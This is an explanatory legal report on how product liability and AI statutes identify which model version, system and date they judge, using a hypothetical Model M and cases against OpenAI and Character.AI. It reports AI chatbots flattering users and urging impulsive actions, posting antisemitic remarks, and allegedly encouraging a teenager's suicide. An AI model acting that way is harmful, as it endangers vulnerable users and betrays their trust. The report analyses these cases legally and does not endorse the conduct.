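# Which version of an AI model legal duties attach to

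## Why "the model" can mean several things in law

Product liability law lets someone injured by a product claim compensation from the company that made or sold it. AI developers also face newer safety statutes, which require them to test a model or publish documents about it even if nobody is ever harmed. A claimant has to identify the defective product, and a developer ordered to test "the model" has to know what to test. This is much harder with an AI model than with a ladder or a car, because a company often sells a succession of different models under one name and can replace one with the next overnight.

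### One name, many versions

A language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude starts with pre-training, a very large computation in which a neural network learns to predict text. This produces weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. Developers then change the weights through further training, or fine-tuning. OpenAI described its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its engineers first train the pre-trained base on ideal answers that people or other models wrote. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each round of training produces different weights. A fixed set of weights that a company offers or uses is a version (engineers also say snapshot or checkpoint), and all the versions that descend from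 one large pre-training run make up a lineage.

A product name does not reliably identify one set of weights. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and by early May 2025 had released five major updates under the same name, each with fresh training. The update of 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it even fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A person who used "GPT-4o" daily that week therefore got the old weights, then the new weights, then the new weights with different instructions, then the old weights again. OpenAI also tests candidate versions on a small share of users, so two people can use the same product at the same time and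 get different weights.

Business customers, who connect their own software to a model, can often choose between a pinned version and an alias, a name that the developer can point at a new version without telling users. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises them that each model ID stands for one pinned version, whose weights never change, and that an updated version gets a new ID. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias. The company's *Changelog* (2026) records that it was repointed on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, with the standing notice that "the underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated". Customers cannot tell from the name alone whether it is a pinned version or an alias. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot.

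Weights are also only part of what reaches the user. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as trained parameters and their architecture (the layout of the network), and an AI system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. They make this distinction because existing laws and standards blur it. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of the 43 define a model only by its place in a system.

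An AI system can change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic warns customers that the request router, the safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) and the sampling logic (the rule for picking each next word) may change under a fixed model ID, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company also updates the system prompt in its Claude apps from time to time, but those updates do not apply to business customers who connect directly. The same weights can therefore run with different instructions on the same day. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both names, and advised customers who rely on images to rerun their evaluations. Some names that look like model names also cover surrounding software. For example, "gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare" designates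 a model paired with software for clinical questions.

Such changes can be significant. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. A court would have to test the company's account, because it moves the fault from the model to the prompt. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case, AlienChat, in which the court had to decide where the fault lay. It convicted an app's developers of producing obscene material and placed the fault with the system rather than the underlying model, because it found that the app's own components had elicited the output.

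All of these changes look alike to the user. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) study the situation in which a system appears to be the same one as before but now gives a different output for the same input, and a person cannot explain why. The cause may be new weights, a new threshold or a redesigned interface.

### Product liability in brief

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and judges rely on the restatements of the American Law Institute, a private body that writes legal rules courts can choose to adopt. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook, reprints the two relevant texts. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from the 1960s, makes a commercial seller liable for harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, and the vast majority of states adopted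 it. The Institute itself replaced that section in 1998 with its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which sorts defects into three kinds.

A ladder has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, say because one rivet is cracked. It has a design defect if every ladder of that type has the same weak rivet and the maker could have used a safer, practicable design, known as a "reasonable alternative design". It has a warning defect if it slips at a shallow angle and the maker didn't put a warning label on it. The Third Restatement's test for each kind of defect applies "at the time of sale or distribution".

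Whether a defect is classed as a manufacturing defect or a design defect affects what a plaintiff must prove. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a man said that the rear axle of his nearly new pickup had come apart and thrown him into two parked cars. A jury awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that a manufacturing defect means a departure from the maker's specifications. Without that element, the court reasoned, a jury might treat a design defect as a manufacturing defect, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

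Copies of one version of an AI model all have the same weights, so the typical manufacturing defect, a single faulty unit, should be rare. Most claims about a model's behaviour will probably be about design or warnings. A fault like the image bug could count as a design defect, because it affected the model for everyone, or as a manufacturing defect, because it departed from what OpenAI had meant to ship.

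Product liability claims also differ in whether the claimant must prove carelessness. In negligence, the claimant must show that the maker owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury, as the University of Minnesota's *Product Liability* explains. Under strict liability, the maker's care is irrelevant, and section 402A applies even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The textbook takes its reasons for strict liability from the California case *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. Unlike the public, a manufacturer can anticipate hazards and guard against them, and it can insure itself and spread the cost over its prices.

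Liability for defective products is also strict under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), so the claimant need not prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

What a maker could have known can still matter under strict liability. The Third Restatement's tests for design and warning defects cover only "foreseeable risks". The EU Directive has a development-risk defence, under which the maker escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defence therefore depends on the date at which the available knowledge is assessed.

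### Three questions that a ladder answers at once

To judge a product, a court therefore needs to know which particular thing's safety is in dispute (the artefact), the date as of which to judge its safety (the defect date), and the date up to which scientific and technical knowledge counts for or against the maker (the knowledge date).

Suppose a manufacturer sells a ladder directly to a customer on 3 May 2019, and it collapses in 2024. The artefact is the ladder in the customer's garage, which an expert can examine. The defect date is the day of sale, because the maker had no control over the ladder after that. The knowledge date is usually the same day, since the design and label were final by then. If the maker learns in 2021 that the alloy cracks in frost and switches to a better one, the change improves new ladders but not the one already sold. Lawyers can therefore usually work from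 the sale date alone, and they seldom need to notice that the artefact, the defect date and the knowledge date are separate questions.

Even a ladder can be sound when it leaves the factory and dangerous when it leaves the shop. This may have happened in the University of Minnesota's worked example, where the ladder had sat for nearly two years in a retailer's warehouse beside a fertiliser that corrodes aluminium. Section 402A requires that the product reach the user "without substantial change" from the condition in which the seller sold it, which would give the manufacturer an argument but not the shop. The manufacturer and the shop are in different positions here only because the ladder physically changed on its way to the buyer, and a laboratory could find the corrosion.

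The user of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, sends text and gets text back but never holds a copy of the product. EU law still treats the model as a product. Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products*, as adopted in 2024, counts software as a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and lists AI systems as an example.

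The artefact might be the version that gave the harmful answer, or the whole system as it stood that day, including its system prompt and filters. If the hazard comes from pre-training and every later version inherited it, a claimant might even want to treat the whole lineage as the artefact. The defect date could be the day the product name first appeared, the day that version came out or the day of the injury. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer's continuing control over a product can move this date past release. The knowledge date need not depend on the choice of artefact or defect date. A court could in principle judge the developer of weights unchanged since September by what the field had learned by January.

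Choosing an early date mostly helps the developer, because hazards become known through use. Choosing a late date helps a claimant who was injured after the hazard was discovered, particularly if the developer could have replaced the version in the meantime but left it running.

### The laws, and an invented model to test them on

Besides US product liability, this report refers often to three laws. The EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products that first reach the EU market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The EU AI Act regulates AI models and systems directly, and authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026 according to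 the National Law Review, imposes transparency and risk-management duties on developers of "frontier models". These are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Model M is a hypothetical model used here to compare these rules. Its developer trained it with 3×10^26 operations, three times the Californian threshold. Versions A, B and C belong to one lineage.

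| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | The developer starts using M inside the company |
| 1 June 2026 | Release of version A |
| 1 September 2026 | Release of version B, retrained for tone |
| 15 October 2026 | First publication of a hazard common to all versions |
| 10 January 2027 | Release of version C, with new agent functions (it can carry out tasks with other software); business customers may keep B |
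| 20 January 2027 | The hazard injures one user of C and one user of B |

Later sections apply each rule to the two injuries. Both happen on the same day and come from the same hazard, but one involves version B, released six weeks before anyone had published the hazard, and the other involves version C, released twelve weeks after. By 20 January the developer had had 97 days to act on the publication, and B was still running. EU law also changes between the two releases. Products placed on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, so if C counts as a new product rather than a continuation of A and B, the two users have claims under different directives.

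## Which design is judged

American courts traditionally judge a product by the condition it was in when it left the seller. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, which Frazier reprints in *Excluding Subsequent Design Modifications in Product Liability Litigation*, therefore covers only products that reach the user without substantial change. An official comment adds that the injured person must prove that the defect existed when the product left the seller. Section 2 of the Third Restatement uses the same point in time and applies it to other kinds of distribution as well as sales.

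A court judges a product's design as of the date the individual item was sold, not the date the product line was introduced. If a carmaker introduces a model in 2019 and sells one of the cars in 2022, a court looks at that car as it was in 2022. Customers never take delivery of a hosted AI model, so a court has to choose another event in place of the sale. The obvious choice is the release of the version, but a court could also choose the day the customer subscribed or the day of the harmful conversation.

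*The Risk of Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, quotes an example from the drafters of the Third Restatement in which a manufacturer develops a safety device for its washing machines. The machines it had already sold "conformed to the best technology available at time of sale", so they were not defective, and the manufacturer need not recall them to fit the device. The drafters feared that manufacturers otherwise "would face incalculable costs" whenever they made a product line safer. This reasoning is weaker for a developer that can protect every user the same day by adding a filter on its own servers.

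### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

California lets a claimant use either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. That test could cover some claims about a chatbot and not others. Most jurors will feel sure that a chatbot should not encourage a child to self-harm, but few will have any expectation about how well a safety classifier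 still works after 200 messages.

The Third Restatement requires more of the claimant, and many states follow it. A design is defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and if not using it made the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant therefore has to describe an alternative and show that the maker could have used it by the date of sale and that it would have prevented or lessened the injury. According to a comment in the Restatement, an alternative that would have helped this claimant is not enough if it would also have introduced equal or greater dangers.

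All of this requires a specific version of the model. For example, an expert can compare version B, as the developer released it on 1 September 2026, with version B plus a particular filter. No such comparison is possible for the whole "Model M" lineage, because its versions differ and some did not exist on that date.

Because a user receives a whole AI system, a claimant can propose an alternative design that keeps the same weights but uses another system prompt or an additional filter. An expert can build that system and run the harmful conversation through it many times. A claim that the developer should have trained the model differently is harder to prove, because someone would have to train the new model to find out how it would have answered.

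EU law does not require a claimant to identify a safer design. A court applying the 2024 Directive considers all circumstances, so a safer design is useful evidence.

### Another version as the safer alternative

An earlier version has an advantage as an alternative design because it already existed, so the developer cannot easily argue that it was impracticable, particularly if the old weights were still on its servers. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it restored the previous version in about a day. A person harmed by that update could point to the previous version as a design that OpenAI had already tested on the public and soon chose over the update.

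But the earlier version must be safer with respect to the hazard that caused the injury. If that hazard comes from pre-training and every version inherited it, going back to an earlier version would not remove it. The developer can also argue that the old version was worse in other ways. It might make more medical errors, for example, which a court applying the risk-utility test would weigh against the hazard. A claimant can avoid much of this argument by proposing the new model with only the old safeguard restored.

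A later version is a weaker candidate, because the maker could not have sold in September what it first built the following January. The claimant can still argue that the maker could have built it by September. In Compliance Magazine describes this as a question for the jury, which decides whether the technology was available at the time of sale and whether the maker should have used it. The answer depends on what the improvement is. If the later version is safer because of two sentences in its system prompt, the developer could almost certainly have written them earlier. If it is safer because of a training method that researchers discovered in December, the September version resembles the washing machine without the new device.

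### Improvements as evidence

Even if a later version cannot itself be the alternative design, a jury that hears about it may conclude that the old one was bad. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits this use. A judge applying it has to settle four things:

1. Whether the change would have made the injury less likely if the maker had made it earlier. A new filter against the hazard would qualify, and a faster model would not. Many courts hold that a later test of the old product is not a "measure" of this kind, so the rule does not exclude it.
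2. Whether the maker made the change after the injury. If it acted after the sale but before the injury, the evidence is generally admissible.
3. Whether the defendant made the change. The rule does not cover a competitor's improvement.
4. What the claimant wants to prove. The rule bars the evidence as proof of negligence or culpable conduct and, since an amendment in 1997, as proof of a defect or of the need for a warning. The claimant may still use it to contradict a witness, or to prove control or feasibility if the maker disputes them.

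The feasibility exception could matter a good deal in AI cases. If a developer argues that nobody could have filtered out the hazard without ruining the model, the plaintiff can offer evidence that the developer installed a filter for it a month after the injury.

State courts apply their own rules, and they have disagreed about strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court admitted evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases. The court considered it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would forgo an improvement, and risk more lawsuits, just to keep evidence from a jury. A federal appeals court took the opposite view in *Werner v. Upjohn* (1980), reasoning that a maker fears the evidence equally whatever the legal theory. According to Frazier, who surveyed the dispute in 1987, neither side had data on how the rule affects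 manufacturers. The 1997 amendment adopted *Werner*'s position for federal courts, but California's state courts still follow *Ault*.

Frazier argued for an earlier cut-off, the date of sale. Since liability under section 402A attaches at the sale, he considered it inconsistent to admit a design change made the month after. Arizona and Idaho had already put that cut-off into statutes. Suppose that the developer of Model M adds a safety filter and the user of version B, injured on 20 January 2027, offers it as proof of a design defect:

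| Date of the filter | Federal court | California court, strict liability | Cut-off at the date of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Admissible | Admissible | Excluded |
| 1 February 2027 | Excluded | Admissible | Excluded |

A ladder may be redesigned once, or not at all, between its sale and an accident. A chatbot's developer may change the product several times between a user's first conversation and the injury, and under the federal rule all of those changes can be admitted as evidence. The same update can also be admissible in one case and not in another, because a filter installed on 10 January comes before an injury on 20 January but after one on 5 January. A judge handling a dozen claims about one chatbot might have to decide separately for each claimant which updates are admissible.

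The EU Directive limits what a court may infer from the existence of a better product, not whether it may be used as evidence. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product", including an update or upgrade, "has already been" put on the market or is put there later. Recital 35 gives consumer choice and innovation as the reasons, and applies the same principle to an earlier version of a product that has received an update. The words "has already been" also cover earlier versions, so a claimant cannot win merely by showing that the version before the harmful one was better.

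The words "sole reason" allow a court to weigh the improvement alongside other facts. Article 7(2) also lists a recall, or another safety intervention by the manufacturer or an authority, among the circumstances a court considers. If the developer withdrew version B for safety reasons after the accident, a federal court in the United States would normally not admit the withdrawal as proof of a defect, but a court applying the 2024 Directive would have to take it into account.

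### What the chatbot lawsuits attack

The most detailed American example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* names the product as "ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model" and pleads that it is defective under both Californian tests. The parents' lawyers argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's confidant and then help him harm himself.

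The plaintiffs also follow the traditional formula, pleading that GPT-4o was defective when it left OpenAI's "exclusive control" and was still in the same condition when Adam used it. This formula fits a hosted model badly, because the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers and the company released several updates under the name GPT-4o in the months when Adam was using it.

In the lawyers' own account, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's rules while Adam was using it. They allege that from July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, the company replaced that rule with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. They say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

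If the product is GPT-4o as launched in May 2024, OpenAI can argue that the February change came too late to be part of the design. If it is ChatGPT as it stood in April 2025, the February change is central, but the plea that nothing changed no longer fits. OpenAI made both changes in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Editing that document does not alter a model's weights, so the Raines may also have to show which version first followed the new rule.

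The lawyers argue that a safer alternative existed because ChatGPT used to refuse, and that OpenAI knew how to make it refuse because it still did so for requests for copyrighted material. They are proposing an earlier safeguard for a later model, which is a stronger argument than asking for the 2022 chatbot back. OpenAI could answer that a flat refusal might abandon some people in crisis, and a jury would then have to weigh the two dangers.

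The Raines also use later evidence. OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included results for GPT-4o from multi-turn conversations. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 73.5% on self-harm instructions in those conversations, after scoring 100% on single prompts. This new test of the old design bears directly on what GPT-4o was like before Adam's death. The parental controls that OpenAI announced after the lawsuit are a true subsequent measure. *Ault* would let the Raines use them in their strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence.

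Finally, the lawyers attack the decision to release GPT-4o at all. They allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. These allegations support the negligence claims but matter less under strict liability, which depends on whether the product was defective rather than on how carefully OpenAI tested it.

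Other plaintiffs also mix claims about the version, the service and the release. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) summarises *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which a family blames ChatGPT "after its upgrade to GPT-4o technology" for the death of a 23-year-old. In a single press release, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that filed three more suits that October, attacked OpenAI's "voluntary decision to release" a defective product, ChatGPT's design defects, and GPT-4o's "design and deployment".

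The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought twelve of these cases together on 3 February, including *Raine* and *Shamblin*. The plaintiffs who sought this coordination had argued that the cases involve the same product "(and even version)", by which they meant GPT-4o, a name that has covered many sets of weights. The order did not decide whether they were right. It found the cases complex enough to manage jointly, recommended San Francisco as the venue, and paused all arguments over the adequacy of the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. In mid-October, lawyers still expected new cases to join.

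In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbots. Her claims concerned the app rather than any numbered model. In a brief excerpted by George Mason University (2026), the company argued that product liability law "does not apply to a service like C.AI". In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the product claims to proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app, rather than from the ideas and expression in its conversations. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled. The ruling supports treating a hosted chatbot as a product, but the judge did not have to distinguish between versions of the app.

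Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mostly over matters other than product design. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, and a secondary one is that it collected children's data without proper consent. The states also accuse the company of rushing from one model release to the next without enough testing, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. For a false safety claim, the important date is when the company made the claim. The states could therefore win on that charge without tying each harm to one set of weights, though they would need to know what the product was like when OpenAI called it safe.

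### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A claimant alleging a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative existed "at the time of sale or distribution", unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". In warning claims, courts would assess the developer's knowledge at the time the product left its control.

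The bill uses the Third Restatement's date but does not explain how it applies to a hosted model. It defines twelve terms, including "design", which covers the choice of training data, fine-tuning and unexpected skills that appear in the product. It does not define sale, distribution or leaving the developer's control. A "substantial modification" must be a deliberate change that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, made by a deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates the system. A developer can also be a deployer, but it would almost certainly have authorised its own update. The definition therefore does not help courts decide when a developer's update creates a new product.

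BillTrack50 lists no action on the bill since it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### The two users of Model M

If an American court treats the release of each version as the sale, the relevant date for the user of version C is 10 January 2027. Versions A and B cannot serve as the safer alternative, because they share the hazard. She could propose C with a filter against the hazard, or C without the agent functions if those functions turned a bad answer into an injury. The developer had 87 days between the publication of the hazard and the release of C, so she has a good chance of showing that one of these designs was practicable in time.

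For the user of version B, the relevant date is 1 September 2026, 44 days before the publication. Version C does not help him either, since it is just as hazardous. He must show that the developer could have used a safer design in September and, in most states, that the risk was foreseeable by then. He may succeed if the developer's own tests had revealed the hazard in August. He will probably lose his design claim if nobody could have suspected the hazard, even though the developer was still running B on its own servers three months after the publication.

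His position is stronger if the sale is more specific to the individual customer. If the business customer had first signed up for B in December, the developer would have distributed it to that customer after the hazard was public, much as with the car from 2022.

A bolder argument is that the developer supplies the model afresh in every session. Vehicle rental is a respectable analogy. American courts apply strict liability to companies that rent out cars and trucks, and these companies supply the same vehicle repeatedly, each time in its condition that day. The Third Restatement's definition of distribution also includes providing a product for use without selling it. The reasoning fits a hosted model even better than a car, because the developer decides which weights, prompt and filters to use in each session. On this view, both injured users received their product on 20 January, 97 days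 after the publication, and the user of B no longer has to prove what was possible in September. The Raines could use the same argument to have the February 2025 change judged as part of the design.

However, a stream of separate performances sounds like a service. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that software has features of both products and services, and that harm from a service usually leads to a negligence inquiry. A claimant who stresses how much the developer does in each session therefore strengthens the defence that Character.AI raised. A court could also treat a subscription as one continuing supply, like a two-year lease. Neither *Garcia* nor the coordination order resolves this. The rental analogy seems sound enough to plead, but a claimant would be wise to add a negligence claim for leaving B in use.

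The EU wording is less favourable to the argument. The 2024 Directive calls any commercial supply of a product for use "making available on the market", which could describe a session, but "placing on the market" is only the first such supply. Ten thousand sessions with version B would include only one first supply, on 1 September 2026, unless each session counts as a separate product. If it did, the Directive would apply from its first day to old hosted software that nobody had changed, and the transitional rule for products already on the market would mean little for such software. The session theory is also less necessary in the EU, because the manufacturer's continuing control can move the defect date later under the Directive.

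The user of B would therefore probably have to rely on the 1985 directive. Under both that directive and the new one, a better later version does not by itself prove a defect. Neither user would have to offer an alternative design. The user of C could argue that people are entitled to expect a model released in January not to have a hazard that anyone could already read about in October.

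## Which date's knowledge counts

The developer of Model M released version B on 1 September 2026, 44 days before anyone publicly reported the hazard that later injured a user. If that user sues, the developer will answer that nobody could have known about the hazard at release. American judges have disagreed since the 1970s about whether this answer matters under strict liability. On the hindsight view, a court treats the maker as if it had known at the time of sale everything known about the product's dangers by the time of trial. On the foresight view, a court counts only what the maker knew or could have known at the time of sale.

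### The hindsight view

In 1973 John Wade, a law school dean, proposed a way to apply strict liability. The court assumes that the maker knew of the product's dangerous condition, so the claimant need not prove it, and asks whether selling the product anyway was negligent. Page Keeton, another leading scholar of the subject, also assumed the maker's knowledge. According to *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1984), a law journal's comment on the case of that name, Keeton would assume the maker had the knowledge available at trial, while Wade would assume only the knowledge available at the time of sale.

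The best-known decision on Keeton's side is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers who had handled asbestos, some of them since the 1930s, sued its manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that until the 1960s doctors thought only workers in asbestos textile mills were in danger, because they breathed much higher concentrations of dust. The court assumed this was true, without deciding the point, and still struck out the defence.

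The court reasoned that strict liability concerns the safety of the product, not the conduct of the maker. Asbestos without a warning label is equally dangerous whether or not any scientist has discovered the danger. Ignorance is an excuse for the maker's failure to warn, and excuses for conduct belong to negligence law. The maker's ignorance is therefore irrelevant to strict liability, even if nobody could have discovered the danger. Borrowing a question from Keeton, the court asked why a maker should be liable for a danger that only a genius could have discovered but not for an equal danger that nobody could have discovered.

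Federal judge Robert Belloni extended this reasoning from warnings to designs in a 1986 ruling on *In Re Hawaii Federal Asbestos Cases*, brought in Hawaii's federal district court by 34 former Pearl Harbor shipyard workers. He relied partly on an Arizona decision that let jurors judge a product's quality by what they had learned at trial. The manufacturers could still present evidence of what scientists had known, but only against the workers' separate negligence claim.

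### The foresight view

Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from its *Beshada* ruling in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). The claimant's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and it turned her teeth grey. The manufacturer, Lederle, said nobody had known of this side effect when it issued its literature for doctors.

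The court agreed with Lederle about the rule, though not about the facts. A jury in a design or warning case judges a choice, such as what to print on a label, and the court thought it could do so fairly only in light of information that the maker had or could have obtained. The court observed that a warning that a product may have some unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". It therefore imputed to the maker only knowledge that was reasonably available or obtainable at the time of distribution. It confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), a judge of the United States District Court for the District of New Jersey found that asbestos manufacturers still had no such defence in New Jersey and that singling them out did not violate their right to equal protection.

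Under the foresight rule, the New Jersey Supreme Court also requires the maker to prove that the information was unavailable, since the maker is the expert and often does its own testing. The maker must keep up with research in its field, and complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers can be enough to require a warning.

Lederle failed partly because of the dates. The trial judge had asked what the company knew in 1960, when the child first took Declomycin. But on 16 November 1962 Lederle wrote to the US drug regulator proposing a warning about tooth discoloration, and it kept selling the drug without one until December 1963. The court said a verdict based on the company's ignorance was indefensible for the doses the child took in 1963. An unchanged drug could therefore have one knowledge date for a dose supplied in 1960 and another for a dose supplied in 1963.

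The Supreme Court of California adopted foresight as the test for warnings in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), which concerned an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976. The claimant must show that the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the maker manufactured and distributed the product. The court described this as the majority view among the states. It explained that a careful maker might reasonably decide against a warning because its own tests had found no danger, and so escape a negligence claim, but would still be strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger. Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented in part, replied that in practice this was often "a distinction without a substantial difference".

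For design claims, by contrast, Judge Belloni read *Barker*, California's leading case on design defects, as letting jurors use hindsight when they weigh a design's benefits against its risks. Justice Allen Broussard, who joined the result in *Anderson*, wrote that evidence of scientific ignorance may be irrelevant if the claimant relies only on what consumers expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who plead both Californian design tests, may therefore have less trouble with the knowledge date on their design claims than on a claim that OpenAI should have warned them.

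Some legislatures have specified which date counts. Florida Statutes' *State-of-the-art defense for products liability* (2006), a provision dating from 1999, requires jurors in a design case to consider the scientific and technical knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product, not when the injury happened.

### Fairness, incentives and insurance

In *Beshada*, the New Jersey Supreme Court thought it unfair that injured workers should bear a loss while the companies that profited from the product, and the public that used it, bore none. The Supreme Court of California objected that this reasoning makes the manufacturer "the virtual insurer" of its product's safe use, which strict liability was never meant to do. Judge Belloni's answer to this objection was that the maker does not pay for every accident, because a claimant must still prove that the product was dangerously defective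 and that the defect caused the injury. That answer is weaker in warning cases, because every product lacks a warning about undiscovered dangers. If the maker's ignorance is irrelevant, the defect becomes very easy to prove.

The asbestos manufacturers also argued that liability for an undiscoverable danger cannot prevent accidents, because the maker could have done nothing about it. The court in *Beshada* replied that what is discoverable depends partly on how much industry invests in safety research, and a maker that has to pay for unknown dangers has a reason to look for them. The Californian court, however, feared that a company might not develop new products at all if later scientific advances could increase its liability for what it sells today.

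The argument about research seems to me stronger for AI than it was for asbestos because of who can do the research.

Any doctor could examine a shipyard worker's lungs, but outsiders can usually study a hosted model only by sending it messages. Its developer can also inspect the weights, the training data and the records of real conversations. Much of what anyone knows about such a model is therefore what its developer chose to find out. The foresight rule covers part of this problem, because it counts dangers that existing tests would have revealed even if the developer never ran them, but only the hindsight rule gives a developer an incentive to invent new tests.

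The asbestos manufacturers argued that nobody can include the cost of an unforeseeable danger in a product's price, so everyone's insurance premiums would rise instead. The court in *Beshada* conceded "some truth" in this but accepted the result. Prices also leave out dangers that a maker could have discovered but did not, and the law makes the maker pay for those. Critics cited in the 1984 comment replied that a company's ability to spread a loss has nothing to do with whether its product was at fault. Insurers cope best with accidents that happen independently. AI makes this harder in practice, because a hazard in weights that millions of people use could injure many of them in the same month.

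*Beshada* also rested on a doubt that trials could settle what was knowable in a given year. Each side would need experts in the history of science, and jurors might also have to decide what scientists would have learned if the industry had spent enough on research. *Feldman* accepts this difficulty and places it on the maker, who has the burden of proof. In an AI case, the experts would argue about weeks rather than decades, but they would probably have better records, since papers, test runs and software changes usually carry exact dates.

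### Knowing of a danger and being able to remove it

Lawyers use the phrase "state of the art" both for what scientists knew about a danger and for what engineers could do about it. The manufacturers in *Beshada* tried to merge the two by describing their ignorance of the danger as a technological barrier to warning about it. The court rejected this argument but expressly left open whether a manufacturer could plead that a safety device did not yet exist.

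The court's example was a car without seatbelts, which may do far more good than harm but is still unsafe if the maker could have added belts without making the car less useful. Even if a court treats a carmaker as having known about crashes, the carmaker could not have installed a safety device that nobody had yet invented. So even a court that judges the danger with hindsight can ask whether a safer design was feasible at the time of sale, as most American courts do when a claimant proposes an alternative.

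The developer of an AI model can have knowledge of a risk or the means to address it without having both. It may know that long conversations weaken the model's safeguards but have no reliable remedy, or it may have a good filter ready but not know which requests to block. In the first case it can still warn users, restrict the feature or delay the release, so its inability to fix the model does not defeat a failure-to-warn claim.

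### The development-risk defence in the EU

For the development-risk defence in the 1985 directive, European legislators chose to judge a producer by what could be known on the day it put the product into circulation. The standard is strict, and the producer bears the burden of proof.

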